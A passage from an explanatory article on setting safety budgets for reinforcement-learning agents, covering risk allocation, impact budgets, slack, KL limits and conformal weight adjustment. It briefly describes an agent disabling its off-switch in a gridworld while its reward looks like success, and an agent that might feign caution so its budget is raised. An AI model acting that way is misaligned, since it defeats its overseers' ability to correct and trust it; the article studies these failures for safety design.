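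The conversion to 2.5 is also exact only if the unsafe steps are spread evenly. If all 25 came at the start, their discounted cost would be about 22, far over the limit. An agent that was safe for the first 370 steps could be unsafe for all of the remaining 630 and stay within 2.5, because discounting reduces late costs to almost nothing. Requiring the limit to hold from every state the agent passes through, not only from the start, prevents this and caps the expected total at about 27.5 unsafe steps.

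### Dividing a total risk over many tasks

Suppose a designer accepts a 1% chance that anything goes wrong in 1,000 tasks. The union bound, or Boole's inequality, gives a safe way to divide this up:

$$P(\text{at least one failure})\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(\text{failure in task } i)$$

If the risks of the individual tasks add up to at most 1%, the overall risk is also at most 1%. Splitting that 1% equally among 1,000 tasks allows each task a risk of 0.001%.

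Ono and colleagues calculate how much the inequality overstates the overall risk. If no two failures can happen together, it is exact. If failures are independent, the true overall risk in the example is 0.995%, only slightly below the 1% limit. If a single cause makes either every task fail or none, the true risk is only 0.001%, a thousandth of what the designer was willing to accept. Ono and colleagues expect the overstatement to be small in most practical problems, since hitting one obstacle usually doesn't mean hitting the others. That reasoning is less convincing for 1,000 tasks done by one trained agent, because the same error could affect all of them.

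Equal shares are also wasteful because taking a risk gains more at some moments than at others. Ono and Williams give the example of a racing driver whose probability of crashing must not exceed 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so the driver should leave a wide margin on the straights and take nearly all the permitted risk at the corner.

To find such a division, their algorithm, Iterative Risk Allocation, starts with equal shares and plans the best route they allow. At steps where the route stays clear of its safety margin, the share is larger than necessary, so the algorithm lowers it part of the way to the risk actually taken. It divides the freed risk equally among the steps where the margin restricts the route, then plans again and repeats until the route stops improving.

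Suppose the paint robot has a total risk limit of 1% for four stretches of floor, split evenly into 0.25% each. Three stretches are open floor, where it uses only 0.01% each, and the fourth is a bumpy ramp, where it uses its whole share. With the algorithm's setting α at 0.3, the share for each open stretch falls to 0.3 × 0.25% + 0.7 × 0.01% = 0.082%. The ramp gets the rest, which raises its share to 0.754%. The robot can now take the ramp faster while the total stays at 1%.

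Ono and Williams tested the algorithm in a simulation of the underwater vehicle, using real maps of the floor of Monterey Bay. Over 20 time steps, the vehicle had to stay as close to the seafloor as possible with at most a 5% chance of hitting it.

| Method | Actual chance of a crash | Average height above the seafloor | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method with uniform shares | under 0.001% | 99.3 m | 1.9 s |
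| Iterative Risk Allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 m | 4.1 s |
| Sampling 20 possible disturbances | 8.5% | 51.1 m | 481 s |

The older method used almost none of its risk allowance and kept the vehicle nearly twice as high as necessary. Dividing the allowance into equal shares explains only part of that waste, because the method also uses a cruder approximation than the union bound. The sampling method got closest to the seafloor but exceeded the risk limit.

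The algorithm never makes the plan worse from one round to the next, but it may not find the best division. In the later paper, Ono and colleagues solve the problem exactly for simple systems without obstacles. They also point out that alternatives don't have to share an allowance. If the car can take either of two routes, each route can have the full 0.1%, because the car will drive only one. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same inequality but adjusts the shares during operation.

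An agent that adjusts its shares of the risk limit as it works must count risks it has already taken, even if nothing went wrong. If it allowed itself a new 1% risk of failure on every task and used all of it, it would have a 99.996% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent tasks. All these methods also need a model that predicts the risk of each step, which an agent learning by trial and error may not have.

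### Fitting budgets in three units together

Limits that are reasonable individually can together forbid everything useful. Suppose an agent has two active plans, and the designer allows 3 units of impact, 1 nat of divergence and a 0.5% risk of harm. Percentages in brackets show how much of each budget a plan would use.

| Plan | Reward | Impact (limit 3) | Divergence (limit 1 nat) | Risk (limit 0.5%) |
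|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 (67%) | 0.5 (50%) | 1% (200%) |
| B | 8 | 4 (133%) | 0.3 (30%) | 0.2% (40%) |

The impact limit rules out B and the risk limit rules out A, so only inaction remains, even though the divergence limit permits both. Raising the impact limit to 4 would allow B, while raising the risk limit to 1% would instead allow A.

To find out which budgets are binding, the designer can drop one at a time and see whether the best permitted plan changes:

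| Budget dropped | Best permitted plan | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | inaction | 0 |
| Impact | B | 8 |
| Divergence | inaction | 0 |
| Risk | A | 5 |

The impact and risk limits are binding here, and the divergence limit is slack. Whether a limit is binding depends on the other limits. With an impact limit of 4, the risk limit becomes slack too, because B is the better plan even without the risk limit.

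This test can miss a problem when every plan breaks two limits. With an impact limit of 1 and a risk limit of 0.1%, both plans fail both, so dropping either limit changes nothing and neither seems to matter. Listing every limit that each plan breaks avoids the mistake. Loosening a limit only slightly can mislead in the same way, since an impact limit of 3.1 frees nothing. (The reward gained per small unit of loosening, known as the shadow price, would be zero.)

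The percentages put three units on a common scale, but adding them would reintroduce an exchange rate by treating one full budget of impact as equal to one full budget of risk. The designer only needs to check whether any percentage exceeds 100%.

Combining the three limits assumes that inaction satisfies the divergence limit. An agent that always does nothing has a divergence of −ln p, where p is how often the reference policy does nothing, so a limit of 1 nat permits inaction only if p is at least 37%. If p is lower, the three limits might permit no plan at all.

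The other assumption is that the limits apply to every run. Limits on averages are looser here too, because the agent could take A on 39% of runs and B on 56%, and do nothing on the rest. It would then earn about 6.4 a run with an average impact of 3 and an average risk of 0.5%.

A divergence limit also restricts risk, but too loosely to make it safe to drop the explicit risk limit. As the previous section showed, a divergence limit of 1 nat can let the probability of a one-in-a-million harm rise to 9.5%.

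### Stating the limit as task reward to give up

A designer can avoid comparing units by deciding how much task reward to sacrifice. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, call this amount the slack (which is different from the slack in a slack budget). The agent first works out the best reward it could earn on its task. Then, among the plans within the slack of that reward, it picks the one with the least harmful side effects.

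Their main example is a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug on the way. The task is measured in time and the side effect in cleaning costs, but the slack is measured only in time. The paint robot earns 10 points if it spills paint, 5 if it takes the careful route and 0 if it stands still. It spills with a slack of 4 but takes the careful route with a slack of 5 or more. A larger slack doesn't make it stand still, because that prevents no more spills than the careful route and ties go to the plan that earns more. More slack therefore makes the agent more cautious, whereas a larger impact budget makes it less cautious.

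In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) calculate the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. They solve the task once normally and once with every harmful action disabled, then take the difference in reward. For the paint robot, this is 10 − 5 = 5. If the task is impossible without the harmful actions, no slack is enough and the user has to choose the slack.

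The calculation requires knowing which actions are harmful. In the experiments, the agent learned this from people or by exploring. About 500 randomly chosen questions were enough to remove much of the harm. However, an agent whose supervisors objected only to severe side effects never learned about the mild ones.

The result may also be a poor trade-off. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case where giving up 25% of the best reward leaves a small expected penalty of 3, and removing that penalty requires giving up 50%. Their algorithm would recommend giving up the 50%.

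Slack also has the problem of equal shares. The planning framework gives each action an allowance of (1 − γ) times the total slack. With a slack of 5 and γ = 0.95, every action may fall short of the best available one by 0.25. This keeps the total loss within 5, but it would rule out the careful paint route if taking it meant losing all 5 points at a single fork. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes an earlier argument that ignoring these bounds can still work in practice, though the total loss is then no longer guaranteed to stay within the slack.

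That paper also gives an example of slack as a percentage, in which a traveller accepts a trip up to 20% longer than the fastest one. Unlike a fixed slack, a percentage stays the same if the designer measures time in seconds instead of minutes. But it depends on where zero is. If the designer adds 100 points to every plan's score, the careful paint route goes from 50% worse than the spill to less than 5% worse.

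Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) later applied the idea to teams of agents that cause harm through their interactions, in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), which uses a similar ranking of objectives outside reinforcement learning, names the extra threshold as the approach's main disadvantage and adds that users may not have a natural order of priorities. With a slack of 3, plans A and B are both close enough to the best reward of 8, so the choice between them depends on that order. An agent that minimizes impact first takes A, and one that minimizes risk first takes B.

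The most serious limitation of slack is that it doesn't cap harm. If every plan within the slack is very harmful, the agent still takes the least harmful one. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. For catastrophic side effects, a designer could apply a hard risk limit first and use slack only to choose among the plans that meet it.

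### One KL limit per objective

In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) avoid the exchange rate by limiting how much each objective can influence learning. Their example is an agent that must complete a task while limiting its energy use, in kilowatt-hours, and its motor effort, in newtons. They doubt that designers can set ordinary limits on these in advance, since it is hard to know how much effort a robot will need.

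Their method repeats two steps. For each objective k, it finds the change in action probabilities that would improve that objective most while staying within a KL divergence of ε_k from the current policy. The solution has the form

$$\frac{q_k(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\propto e^{Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k}$$

where π is the current policy, q_k is the improved one for objective k, and the algorithm calculates η_k from ε_k. It then trains a single new policy to match all the q_k together. Multiplying one objective's reward by 20 also multiplies its η_k by 20, so the two cancel and q_k stays the same.

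Suppose a policy goes left or right with equal probability, and one objective favours left while the other favours right. With a limit of 0.01 nats, each objective can raise the probability of its preferred action from 50% to about 57%. If both objectives have that limit, their effects cancel out. If the second objective's limit is only 0.002 nats, it can raise the probability of going right to about 53%, and the combined policy goes left about 52% of the time. Over many updates, the policy keeps shifting towards left.

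Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale in a small problem with three actions and two objectives. When they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, an agent trained with fixed weights switched to that objective even where the weights favoured the second. The agent trained with KL limits did not change its choices. When they multiplied the penalty for effort by 10 in a simulated running task, agents with KL limits still ran well, but those with fixed weights no longer did.

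The ratio of the limits matters more than their size. In a game where an agent trades treasure against time, similar ratios led to similar choices whether the limit for time was 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 nats. The researchers usually pick values between 0.001 and 0.1. Higher values can make training unstable, and lower ones slow it down. The researchers recommend a larger limit for the task than for the penalties, because otherwise the agent may learn to do nothing. For a real robot arm that had to put a peg in a hole gently, they used 0.1 for the task and 0.05 for force. The arm improved on both from the start, while two versions with fixed weights each concentrated on one objective early in training. This comparison used only one trained policy per setting.

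Each of these KL limits applies to a single update and measures distance from the current policy rather than a trusted one, so they aren't budgets in the sense of the previous section. Setting the limits at 0.05 nats for impact and 0.1 nats for the task doesn't determine whether the final agent causes 2 units of impact or 20. A designer who needs to keep the risk of an accident below 0.5% still has to set that limit separately and measure whether the trained agent meets it.

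## Choosing the size of a budget by starting small and raising it

A designer who can't calculate the right size for an impact budget can look for it by trial, starting with a budget so small that the agent does nothing and raising it until the agent does something useful. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein describe the equivalent for a penalty, where the designer starts with a very large weight and reduces it until the agent acts. In Turner's 2018 proposal, the budget is N, the number of paperclip-sized units of impact that the agent may use. The designer raises N slowly and stops at the first value that produces a useful agent, because nobody knows which new plans N + 1 allows until they try it.

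Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. Designers know so little about the right weight that they also don't know how fast to reduce it. Designers might take a million steps in the range where the agent does nothing, and then skip past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour.

There may also be no budget that is both safe and useful. Once an AI has visibly done anything, people may report and comment on it, and the news could affect economic policy or the development of AI. If all of that counts as impact, the agent must either do nothing or have a large impact. For some tasks, the intended result is a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of aiming a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, which a single low-impact AI would not do. They therefore look for ways to exempt the intended effect from the measure, such as ignoring the content of the agent's output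 message. This still discourages the agent from influencing the world in other ways, but it doesn't limit what the message can do.

### When a larger allowance changes the plan

In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, posted as TurnTrout (2020), Turner worked out when a jump to dangerous behaviour can happen. The agent has an allowance R, and each plan p has an impact I(p) and a utility u(p), which measures how well it does the task. R can either cap impact or set a penalty weight λ = 1/R. In the second form, which Turner calls scaled, the agent maximizes u(p) − I(p)/R.

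In both forms, the agent does nothing if R is small enough and ignores impact if R is large enough. The designer needs to know how the agent behaves at values of R in between.

Under a cap, a plan becomes available when R reaches its impact. In the scaled form, a plan q with more utility and more impact than p scores higher than p when

$$u(q)-\frac{I(q)}{R}>u(p)-\frac{I(p)}{R}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R>\frac{I(q)-I(p)}{u(q)-u(p)}$$

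The more useful plan therefore takes over once R exceeds the ratio of extra impact to extra utility. Suppose a cleaning robot has four plans:

| Plan | Utility | Impact | Takes over at, capped | Takes over at, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Tidy | 0.5 | 1 | R = 1 | R = 2 |
| Thorough | 0.8 | 2 | R = 2 | R = 3.3 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 20 | R = 20 | R = 90 |

In the scaled form, the catastrophe scores the same as doing nothing at R = 20, but the thorough plan already scores 0.7 there. The catastrophe has 18 more units of impact than the thorough plan and only 0.2 more utility, so the two plans score the same at R = 18/0.2 = 90.

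Turner illustrates the same effect with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but compared with mowing it adds only $25 for three more hours, or about $8.33 an hour. Someone who values an hour at $10 should mow the lawn. Similarly, once the robot has a good low-impact plan, a more drastic one looks less worthwhile than it did when the alternative was doing nothing.

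### The buffer between useful and catastrophic plans

Let R_sat be a value by which the agent is certain to have found a satisfactory plan, and R_cat a value below which it never chooses a catastrophe. Turner calls the arrangement α-buffered, for a positive number α, if

$$R_{\text{cat}}\ \ge\ (1+\alpha)\,R_{\text{sat}}$$

If tidying is good enough, the cleaning robot's buffer in the scaled form ranges from 2 to 90, a factor of 45, so α is 44. Under a cap, it ranges from 1 to 20, a factor of 20, so α is 19. If only the thorough plan is good enough, the factor is 27 in the scaled form and 10 under a cap.

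Designers rarely have a complete list of plans, so Turner gives a criterion that needs less information. It assumes that utility stays between 0 and 1 and that doing nothing has no impact. Let I_cat be the smallest impact that any catastrophe could have, and I_sat the largest impact of any satisfactory plan. (Clumsy plans don't count towards I_sat if another plan gives more utility for no more impact, because the agent would never choose them.) Let Δu be the difference in utility between the best and worst satisfactory plans. The scaled form then has a buffer of at least α if

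$$\frac{I_{\text{cat}}}{I_{\text{sat}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1+\alpha}{\Delta u}$$

For example, if every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any satisfactory plan, and Δu is 0.3, then 1 + α can be as high as 3, so α can be as high as 2.

The criterion combines two simple bounds:

- Because utility is at most 1, a catastrophe can't beat doing nothing until R exceeds I_cat.
- The best satisfactory plan loses at most I_sat/R to the penalty. Once R reaches I_sat/Δu, that loss is at most Δu, so the plan still scores at least as much as the utility of the worst satisfactory plan. Anything less useful than that scores lower, even with no impact at all.

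For the cleaning robot, these bounds guarantee a satisfactory plan by R = 2/0.3, or about 6.7, and no catastrophe before R = 20. The ratio between these values is 3, far below the true ratio of 27 or 45, because the criterion has to hold for every set of plans that shares the same few numbers.

A refined version also uses u_low, the utility of the worst satisfactory plan. It compares the catastrophe with a satisfactory plan instead of with inaction:

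$$\frac{I_{\text{cat}}-I_{\text{sat}}}{I_{\text{sat}}}\cdot\frac{\Delta u}{1-u_{\text{low}}}\ \ge\ 1+\alpha$$

For the robot, the left side is 9 × 0.3/0.5 = 5.4. In Turner's own example, with a ratio of 10, a Δu of 0.3 and a u_low of 0.4, it is 4.5, so α is 3.5. (The post gives α as 4.5, which is the value of 1 + α.)

The designer can increase Δu by accepting a lower utility. If the robot's owner would settle for 0.2, Δu rises to 0.6 and the simple criterion guarantees α = 5. If the owner accepts only the best of the satisfactory plans, Δu is zero and the criterion gives no guarantee.

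Overman and Bayati object that AUP offers no principled way to choose λ. They derive a matching safe limit, in which λ is high enough if it is at least B/κ, where B is the largest utility gain over the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. For the cleaning robot, this limit is a λ of at least 1/20, or an R of at most 20.

### If the catastrophe has a utility of 100

Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the catastrophe a utility of 100 instead of 1. In the scaled form, the robot now switches from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe at R = 20/100 = 0.2, long before the tidy plan would become worthwhile at R = 2. No larger R makes it choose the tidy or thorough plan. Under a cap, the robot still can't choose the catastrophe until R = 20.

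Donald Hobson, commenting on Turner's post, imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. An agent using the scaled form would choose this plan at almost any R, so Hobson preferred a constraint. Turner replied that utility lies between 0 and 1, which rules out such a plan, and that there are good theoretical reasons not to use constraints. Turner conceded that the buffer is simpler to state for a constraint, since it is the impact of the first catastrophe divided by the impact of the first reasonable plan.

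The reply is correct as long as the bound holds, since the scaled form is then at least as strict as a cap of R. But the bound must apply to what the agent maximizes. In reinforcement learning, Turner takes utility to be the discounted total of rewards. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, that total can reach 250 at γ = 0.996, and the agent could then choose a catastrophe once R reaches a 250th of the catastrophe's impact. The designer can prevent this by rescaling the total, but a bug that lets the agent collect rewards above 1 would bring the problem back. A cap works even if the reward is wrong, which matters because errors in the reward are the main reason for having an impact budget.

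A bound on utility also helps little if ordinary plans fall far short of it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* recommends choosing the bound so that the agent can get close to the maximum fairly easily. Suppose utility is the number of paperclips made divided by a billion. A plan that makes 1,000 paperclips has a utility of one millionth, so Δu is at most one millionth, and the simple criterion fails unless catastrophes have more than a million times the plan's impact. If the designer instead caps the count at 1,000 paperclips and divides by 1,000, the same plan has a utility of 1.

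Turner prefers the scaled form partly because it tends to place catastrophes further along. Whether this widens the buffer depends on how useful the satisfactory plans are. Take one satisfactory plan with utility u and one catastrophe with utility 1 and k times the impact. The cap's buffer is a factor of k, and the scaled form's is

$$\frac{(k-1)\,u}{1-u}$$

| Utility of the satisfactory plan | Buffer factor, capped (k = 20) | Buffer factor, scaled (k = 20) |
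|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.1 |
| 0.04 | 20 | none, the catastrophe comes first |

The scaled form has the wider buffer only if the satisfactory plan achieves more than about half of the maximum utility. If the plan's utility is below 1/k, no value of R makes the agent choose it, and loosening the penalty produces the jump that Armstrong and Levinstein feared.

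### What the designer has to know beforehand

To apply the criterion, a designer needs four numbers: the smallest impact of a catastrophe, the largest impact of a satisfactory plan, and the highest and lowest utilities that count as satisfactory. Turner points out that a designer who has these numbers can choose a suitable R on the first try. For the cleaning robot, any R between 6.7 and 20 would work.

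The designer can get most of these numbers from one example of a good plan. Suppose someone finds a way to clean thoroughly that has a utility of 0.8 and an impact of 2. The designer can then ignore any less useful plan with an impact of 2 or more, because the agent would prefer this one. This plan therefore gives the designer the highest satisfactory utility and the largest satisfactory impact, at least for plans no more useful than this one. The designer chooses the lowest satisfactory utility.

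The impact of the smallest catastrophe is much harder to estimate. The designer can't cause catastrophes to measure their impact, and overlooking one is enough to invalidate the estimate. Turner accepts that reasoning about this impact will be informal, but argues that it at least concerns the right quantity, unlike a vague hope that the penalty is severe enough.

The assumption that catastrophes have far more impact than useful plans may also be wrong. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, expects the world to go wrong gradually, as people rely on AI to handle changes they no longer understand. They would then want AI to help negotiate agreements and reform institutions, which are high-impact tasks. He asks in what sense the terrible outcomes would have more objective impact than the intended ones. If their impact would be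 about the same, the ratio I_cat/I_sat is close to 1 and the criterion provides no guarantee.

Starting small helps even a designer who thinks the four numbers are known. Suppose the cleaning robot has a fifth plan that nobody thought of, a catastrophe with a utility of 1 and an impact of only 3. In the scaled form, the robot switches from the thorough plan to this one at R = (3 − 2)/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so a designer who trusts the calculation and starts at 6.7 gets the catastrophe immediately. A designer who starts near zero and raises R in small steps sees the robot tidying at R = 2 and can stop there.

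### How large each increase should be

If the buffer is α, the designer can multiply R by up to 1 + α at a time without skipping the safe range. Any setting that hasn't produced a satisfactory plan must be below R_sat, so multiplying it by 1 + α gives less than R_cat. With α = 2, the designer could triple R each time, but doubling it leaves room for error.

Lowering the penalty weight in equal steps is much more dangerous. Suppose the cleaning robot's designer starts with λ = 1,000,000 and lowers it by 1 at a time. After 999,999 steps, λ is 1 and the robot is still doing nothing, because the tidy plan needs a λ below 0.5. The next step lowers λ to 0, which removes the penalty and causes the catastrophe. This matches Armstrong and Levinstein's scenario almost exactly, even though the robot has a wide safe range, from λ = 0.5 down to about 0.011. If the designer halves λ each time instead,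 the robot starts tidying after 21 steps.

Equal steps in N have the opposite pattern. Going from N = 1 to N = 2 doubles the allowance, while going from 100 to 101 raises it by 1%, so the first few increases are the riskiest. If useful plans appear at 1.2 units and catastrophes at 1.8, raising N from 1 to 2 skips the whole safe range. A designer can avoid this by choosing a smaller reference action as the unit. Later increases are safer but slow. Going from 1 unit to 1,000 takes 999 one-unit increases, compared with 10 doublings.

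The buffer is only a ratio, so a designer can't use it to choose the starting budget. Turner gives an exercise in which a team has proved that its agent is 1-buffered and plans to start at R = 1. The plan is flawed because nobody has shown that R = 1 is safe. If the cleaning robot's designer measured impact in units 1,000 times as large, the three switches in the scaled form would come at 0.002, 0.0033 and 0.09. The buffer would be the same, but a robot that started at R = 1 would cause the catastrophe at once.

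Turner proposes starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it in steps of the same size. As long as utility stays between 0 and 1, the agent's first plan can't have more measured impact than making one paperclip. Designers who are unsure of the unit should start lower, since starting 1,000 times too low adds only ten steps if they double R each time.

These calculations assume that the agent finds the best plan for the current R, which a trained agent may not do. An agent that learned to stand still under a strict allowance may keep standing still after better plans have become worthwhile. The designer could then conclude that R is still too small and raise it past the safe range before the agent starts exploring again. Training a new agent at every setting reduces this risk, but each step then requires a full training run.

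Some training methods also change a limit gradually, but towards a value that the designer has already chosen. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) starts with a very strict safety budget and raises it to the target, because its experiments usually showed smaller bursts of unsafe behaviour with smaller budgets. Other methods start loose and tighten:

- *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts at a multiple of the target and lowers the limit evenly, so that the agent can explore before it settles on a safe but poor policy. With a target of 25 and a multiple of 2, the limit would fall from 50 to 37.5 halfway through the schedule and reach 25 at the end.
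- *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) starts at the agent's current level of cost and shrinks the limit smoothly, to avoid spikes in cost and swings in the penalty weight.

Starting with a large budget is reasonable in a simulator, where unsafe exploration harms nobody. With a real agent, it would defeat the purpose of searching for a safe limit, because the search would begin with budgets large enough to be dangerous.

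### When to stop

The buffer justifies raising R until the first satisfactory plan appears, but not much further. Suppose α is 2 and the designer has been doubling R. The satisfactory plan became optimal somewhere between the previous setting and the current one, so catastrophes can't begin below three times the previous setting, or 1.5 times the current one. Doubling R again could therefore allow a catastrophe.

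Turner's 2018 proposal credits someone named only as Abram with the worry that people will keep raising N after the agent already works. If an agent does a job fairly well, its owners have a reason to allow it a little more impact, and the same reason still applies after each increase. Turner agreed that the scheme invites this greed but saw no way to find the lowest workable level automatically without building in human values. Turner still preferred raising N to a method with no adjustable setting, where nobody would know in advance how much impact the agent would tolerate.

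The cleaning robot shows how experience can mislead such owners. Suppose they start at R = 0.01 in the scaled form and keep doubling:

| R | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0.01 to 1.28 | nothing |
| 2.56 | tidies |
| 5.12 | cleans thoroughly |
| 10.24 to 81.92 | cleans thoroughly |
| 163.84 | causes the catastrophe |

After the robot begins to clean thoroughly, four more doublings of R don't change its behavior. Each doubling brings the catastrophe closer, but the owners could easily conclude that R no longer matters.

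Competition makes it harder to stop in time. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner's list of possible objections, notes that starting with a low budget and raising it slowly adds training time, which developers under pressure may try to cut. If several groups have powerful AI that they can't align, the first to set the budget too high, or to drop the impact measure altogether, "ends the game" for everyone. Knowing the four numbers would shorten the search and so reduce the temptation to rush it, but it wouldn't stop a group that wants more impact than the safe range allows.

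Turner also argued that starting small helps against an agent that would only pretend to be cautious. An agent with a small budget gains nothing by holding back to benefit a different agent that will later have a larger budget, so it should do its best with what it has. This argument is weaker if the same agent keeps running while its budget grows, because it could learn that doing nothing leads its designer to raise the budget.

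The designer also has to look at more than the agent's reward when deciding whether to stop. Turner and colleagues suggest from their gridworld results that designers can lower λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough. But in their off-switch environment, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch. A designer who lowered λ from a high value would see the model-free agent do nothing useful until λ reached about 1, then reach the goal and collect its full task reward. Based on reward alone, this would look like success, even though the agent had disabled its off-switch. Smaller steps wouldn't have helped, because the impact measure gave disabling the switch almost no penalty.

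## Adjusting caution to a target rate of observed harm

To judge an agent by more than its task reward, a designer needs some record of the harm it does. In early experiments on impact penalties, researchers supplied that record themselves. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) used small gridworlds in which an agent could, for example, irreversibly push a box into a corner or take a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300, trained every agent for 10,000 episodes, and kept the weight with the best average performance over the last 100. They measured performance with a second score, which the agent never observed, that covered both how well the agent did its task and whether it did so safely.

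This search is a fair way to compare penalties because it uses the best setting for each one. It is much less useful for choosing a real agent's weight, since it requires a function that already scores the side effects. A designer who could write that function for a factory could add it to the reward and drop the impact penalty, which is meant to cover harms that nobody listed. Designers could instead tune the weight on known harms, such as spilled paint, and hope that it also prevents unknown ones. The SafeLife experiments offer some support for this, because settings tuned on one task also reduced side effects on the other three. The gridworld results don't test it, because Krakovna and colleagues picked a new weight for each environment.

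Recognizing harm after it happens is easier than scoring it in advance, so the designer can choose a tolerable rate of harm, α, and let experience determine the weight.

### A weight that follows the harm

After each step, someone or something assigns a loss ℓ, which is 1 if the step did harm and 0 if it didn't. The weight then changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

With α = 0.05 and a step size η of 0.1, a harmful step raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps cancel one harmful step, so λ holds steady only if one step in twenty is harmful. The formula closely resembles the Lagrangian update used in training, but here it adjusts an agent that is already deployed.

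Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, proved that this rule controls the long-run rate of harm. The name comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use past errors to set the margin around new predictions. The proof needs enough caution to remove the excess harm. More exactly, there must be a weight λ_safe such that if λ stays at or above it for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is no more than α. The K steps allow for momentum, since a moving robot may not be able to change course at once. (In the original paper λ runs the other way, with larger values meaning less caution.)

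Adding up the updates over T steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ell_t=\alpha+\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta\,T}$$

so the rate of harm can exceed α only if λ has risen. But λ can't rise forever. It moves by at most η per step, and K steps above λ_safe can't leave it higher than it was before them, so it never passes λ_safe + Kη. Therefore, if λ starts no higher than λ_safe + η,

$$\text{rate of harm}\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}}-\lambda_0)/\eta+K}{T}$$

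The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations the agent meets. If α is 0.05, η is 0.1, λ starts at 0, K is 1 and the safe weight is 1, the numerator of the last term is 11.

| Steps | Most harmful steps possible | Highest rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 61 | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 511 | 5.1% |

The agent may do harm on five steps in every hundred, plus eleven more steps over its whole lifetime. Starting at λ = 1 would cut those eleven extra steps to one. A designer who doesn't know the safe weight can start too high without adding any harm, but λ takes time to fall. For example, it would take 1,800 harmless steps to go from 10 to 1.

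The target α is a rate and needs no conversion, but η must grow with the reward scale, as in Lagrangian training. Multiplying all task rewards by 10 without changing η would raise the number of extra harmful steps from 11 to 101.

Lekeufack and colleagues' robot test shows how much η can matter. The test covered a single scene, in which a simulated robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from drone footage. The rule adjusted the weight on keeping away from them, with a target average distance of at least 2 metres. The robot hit someone with η = 50, but crossed safely in 16 to 17 seconds with η at 100, 500 or 1,000. A robot that ignored people took 8.6 seconds and had a collision, and the most cautious one never arrived. Even the safe runs came within 1.3 metres of a pedestrian, because the target applied only to the average.

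### The rule spends its whole allowance

Overman and Bayati use an example to prove that some early harm can be unavoidable. An agent chooses between a harmless baseline and a harmful action that is worth 1 point more and has a penalty of 1. With the settings above, it takes the harmful action eleven times in a row before λ passes 1.

The agent then chooses the baseline for ten steps while λ drifts back below 1, and does harm once. From then on, it repeats a cycle of nineteen baseline steps followed by one harmful step. After 100 steps it has done harm 15 times, one short of the bound. A fixed weight of 1 would have prevented all 15 harms, but the rule never settles at that weight because every harmless step lowers the penalty. Designers should therefore choose an α that they would accept as the actual rate of harm, not just as a worst case.

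A long harmless period creates another problem, because the rule lets λ fall below zero. Starting from λ = 1, a thousand harmless steps bring it down to −4, which turns the penalty into a bonus for departing from the baseline. If a harmful action then becomes attractive, the agent could take it 53 times in a row before λ returns to 1. Stopping λ at zero limits this to 11 times, and the bound still holds.

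The same update can adjust a budget. Lekeufack and colleagues suggest that an agent choose the most useful decision whose predicted loss is below a cap, which falls after harm and rises otherwise. In one of their simulations, the rule directly set the speed of a conveyor belt from which a robot grabbed items. The chance of a failed grasp was a fifth of the speed (on a scale from 0 to 1), so the right speed for a 5% failure rate was 0.25. The rule did as well as a controller given this information in advance.

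With a target rate of observed harm, the search in the previous section would keep raising the impact budget until the agent did harm. That is acceptable if the first harm is a dropped item, but not if it is a catastrophe.

Even a tiny α doesn't make the rule safe for catastrophes. If α is one in a million, the bound still allows the eleven extra harmful steps, and the guaranteed rate takes 11 million steps to fall to twice the target. The weight also rises only after a catastrophe has happened. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare disasters and recommend monitoring individual actions separately for those.

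If the designer has a simulator or suitable records, some of the learning can happen before deployment. Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version of the method that chooses the least cautious setting that keeps harm low enough on test cases. With 100 test cases and a target of 5%, the agent may do harm in at most four. The designer has to replay every case at many settings, and the guarantee assumes that more caution never increases the loss and that new cases resemble the old ones. Prinster and colleagues also calibrate in advance, using records from a safe policy.

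### Tests on text games and a gridworld

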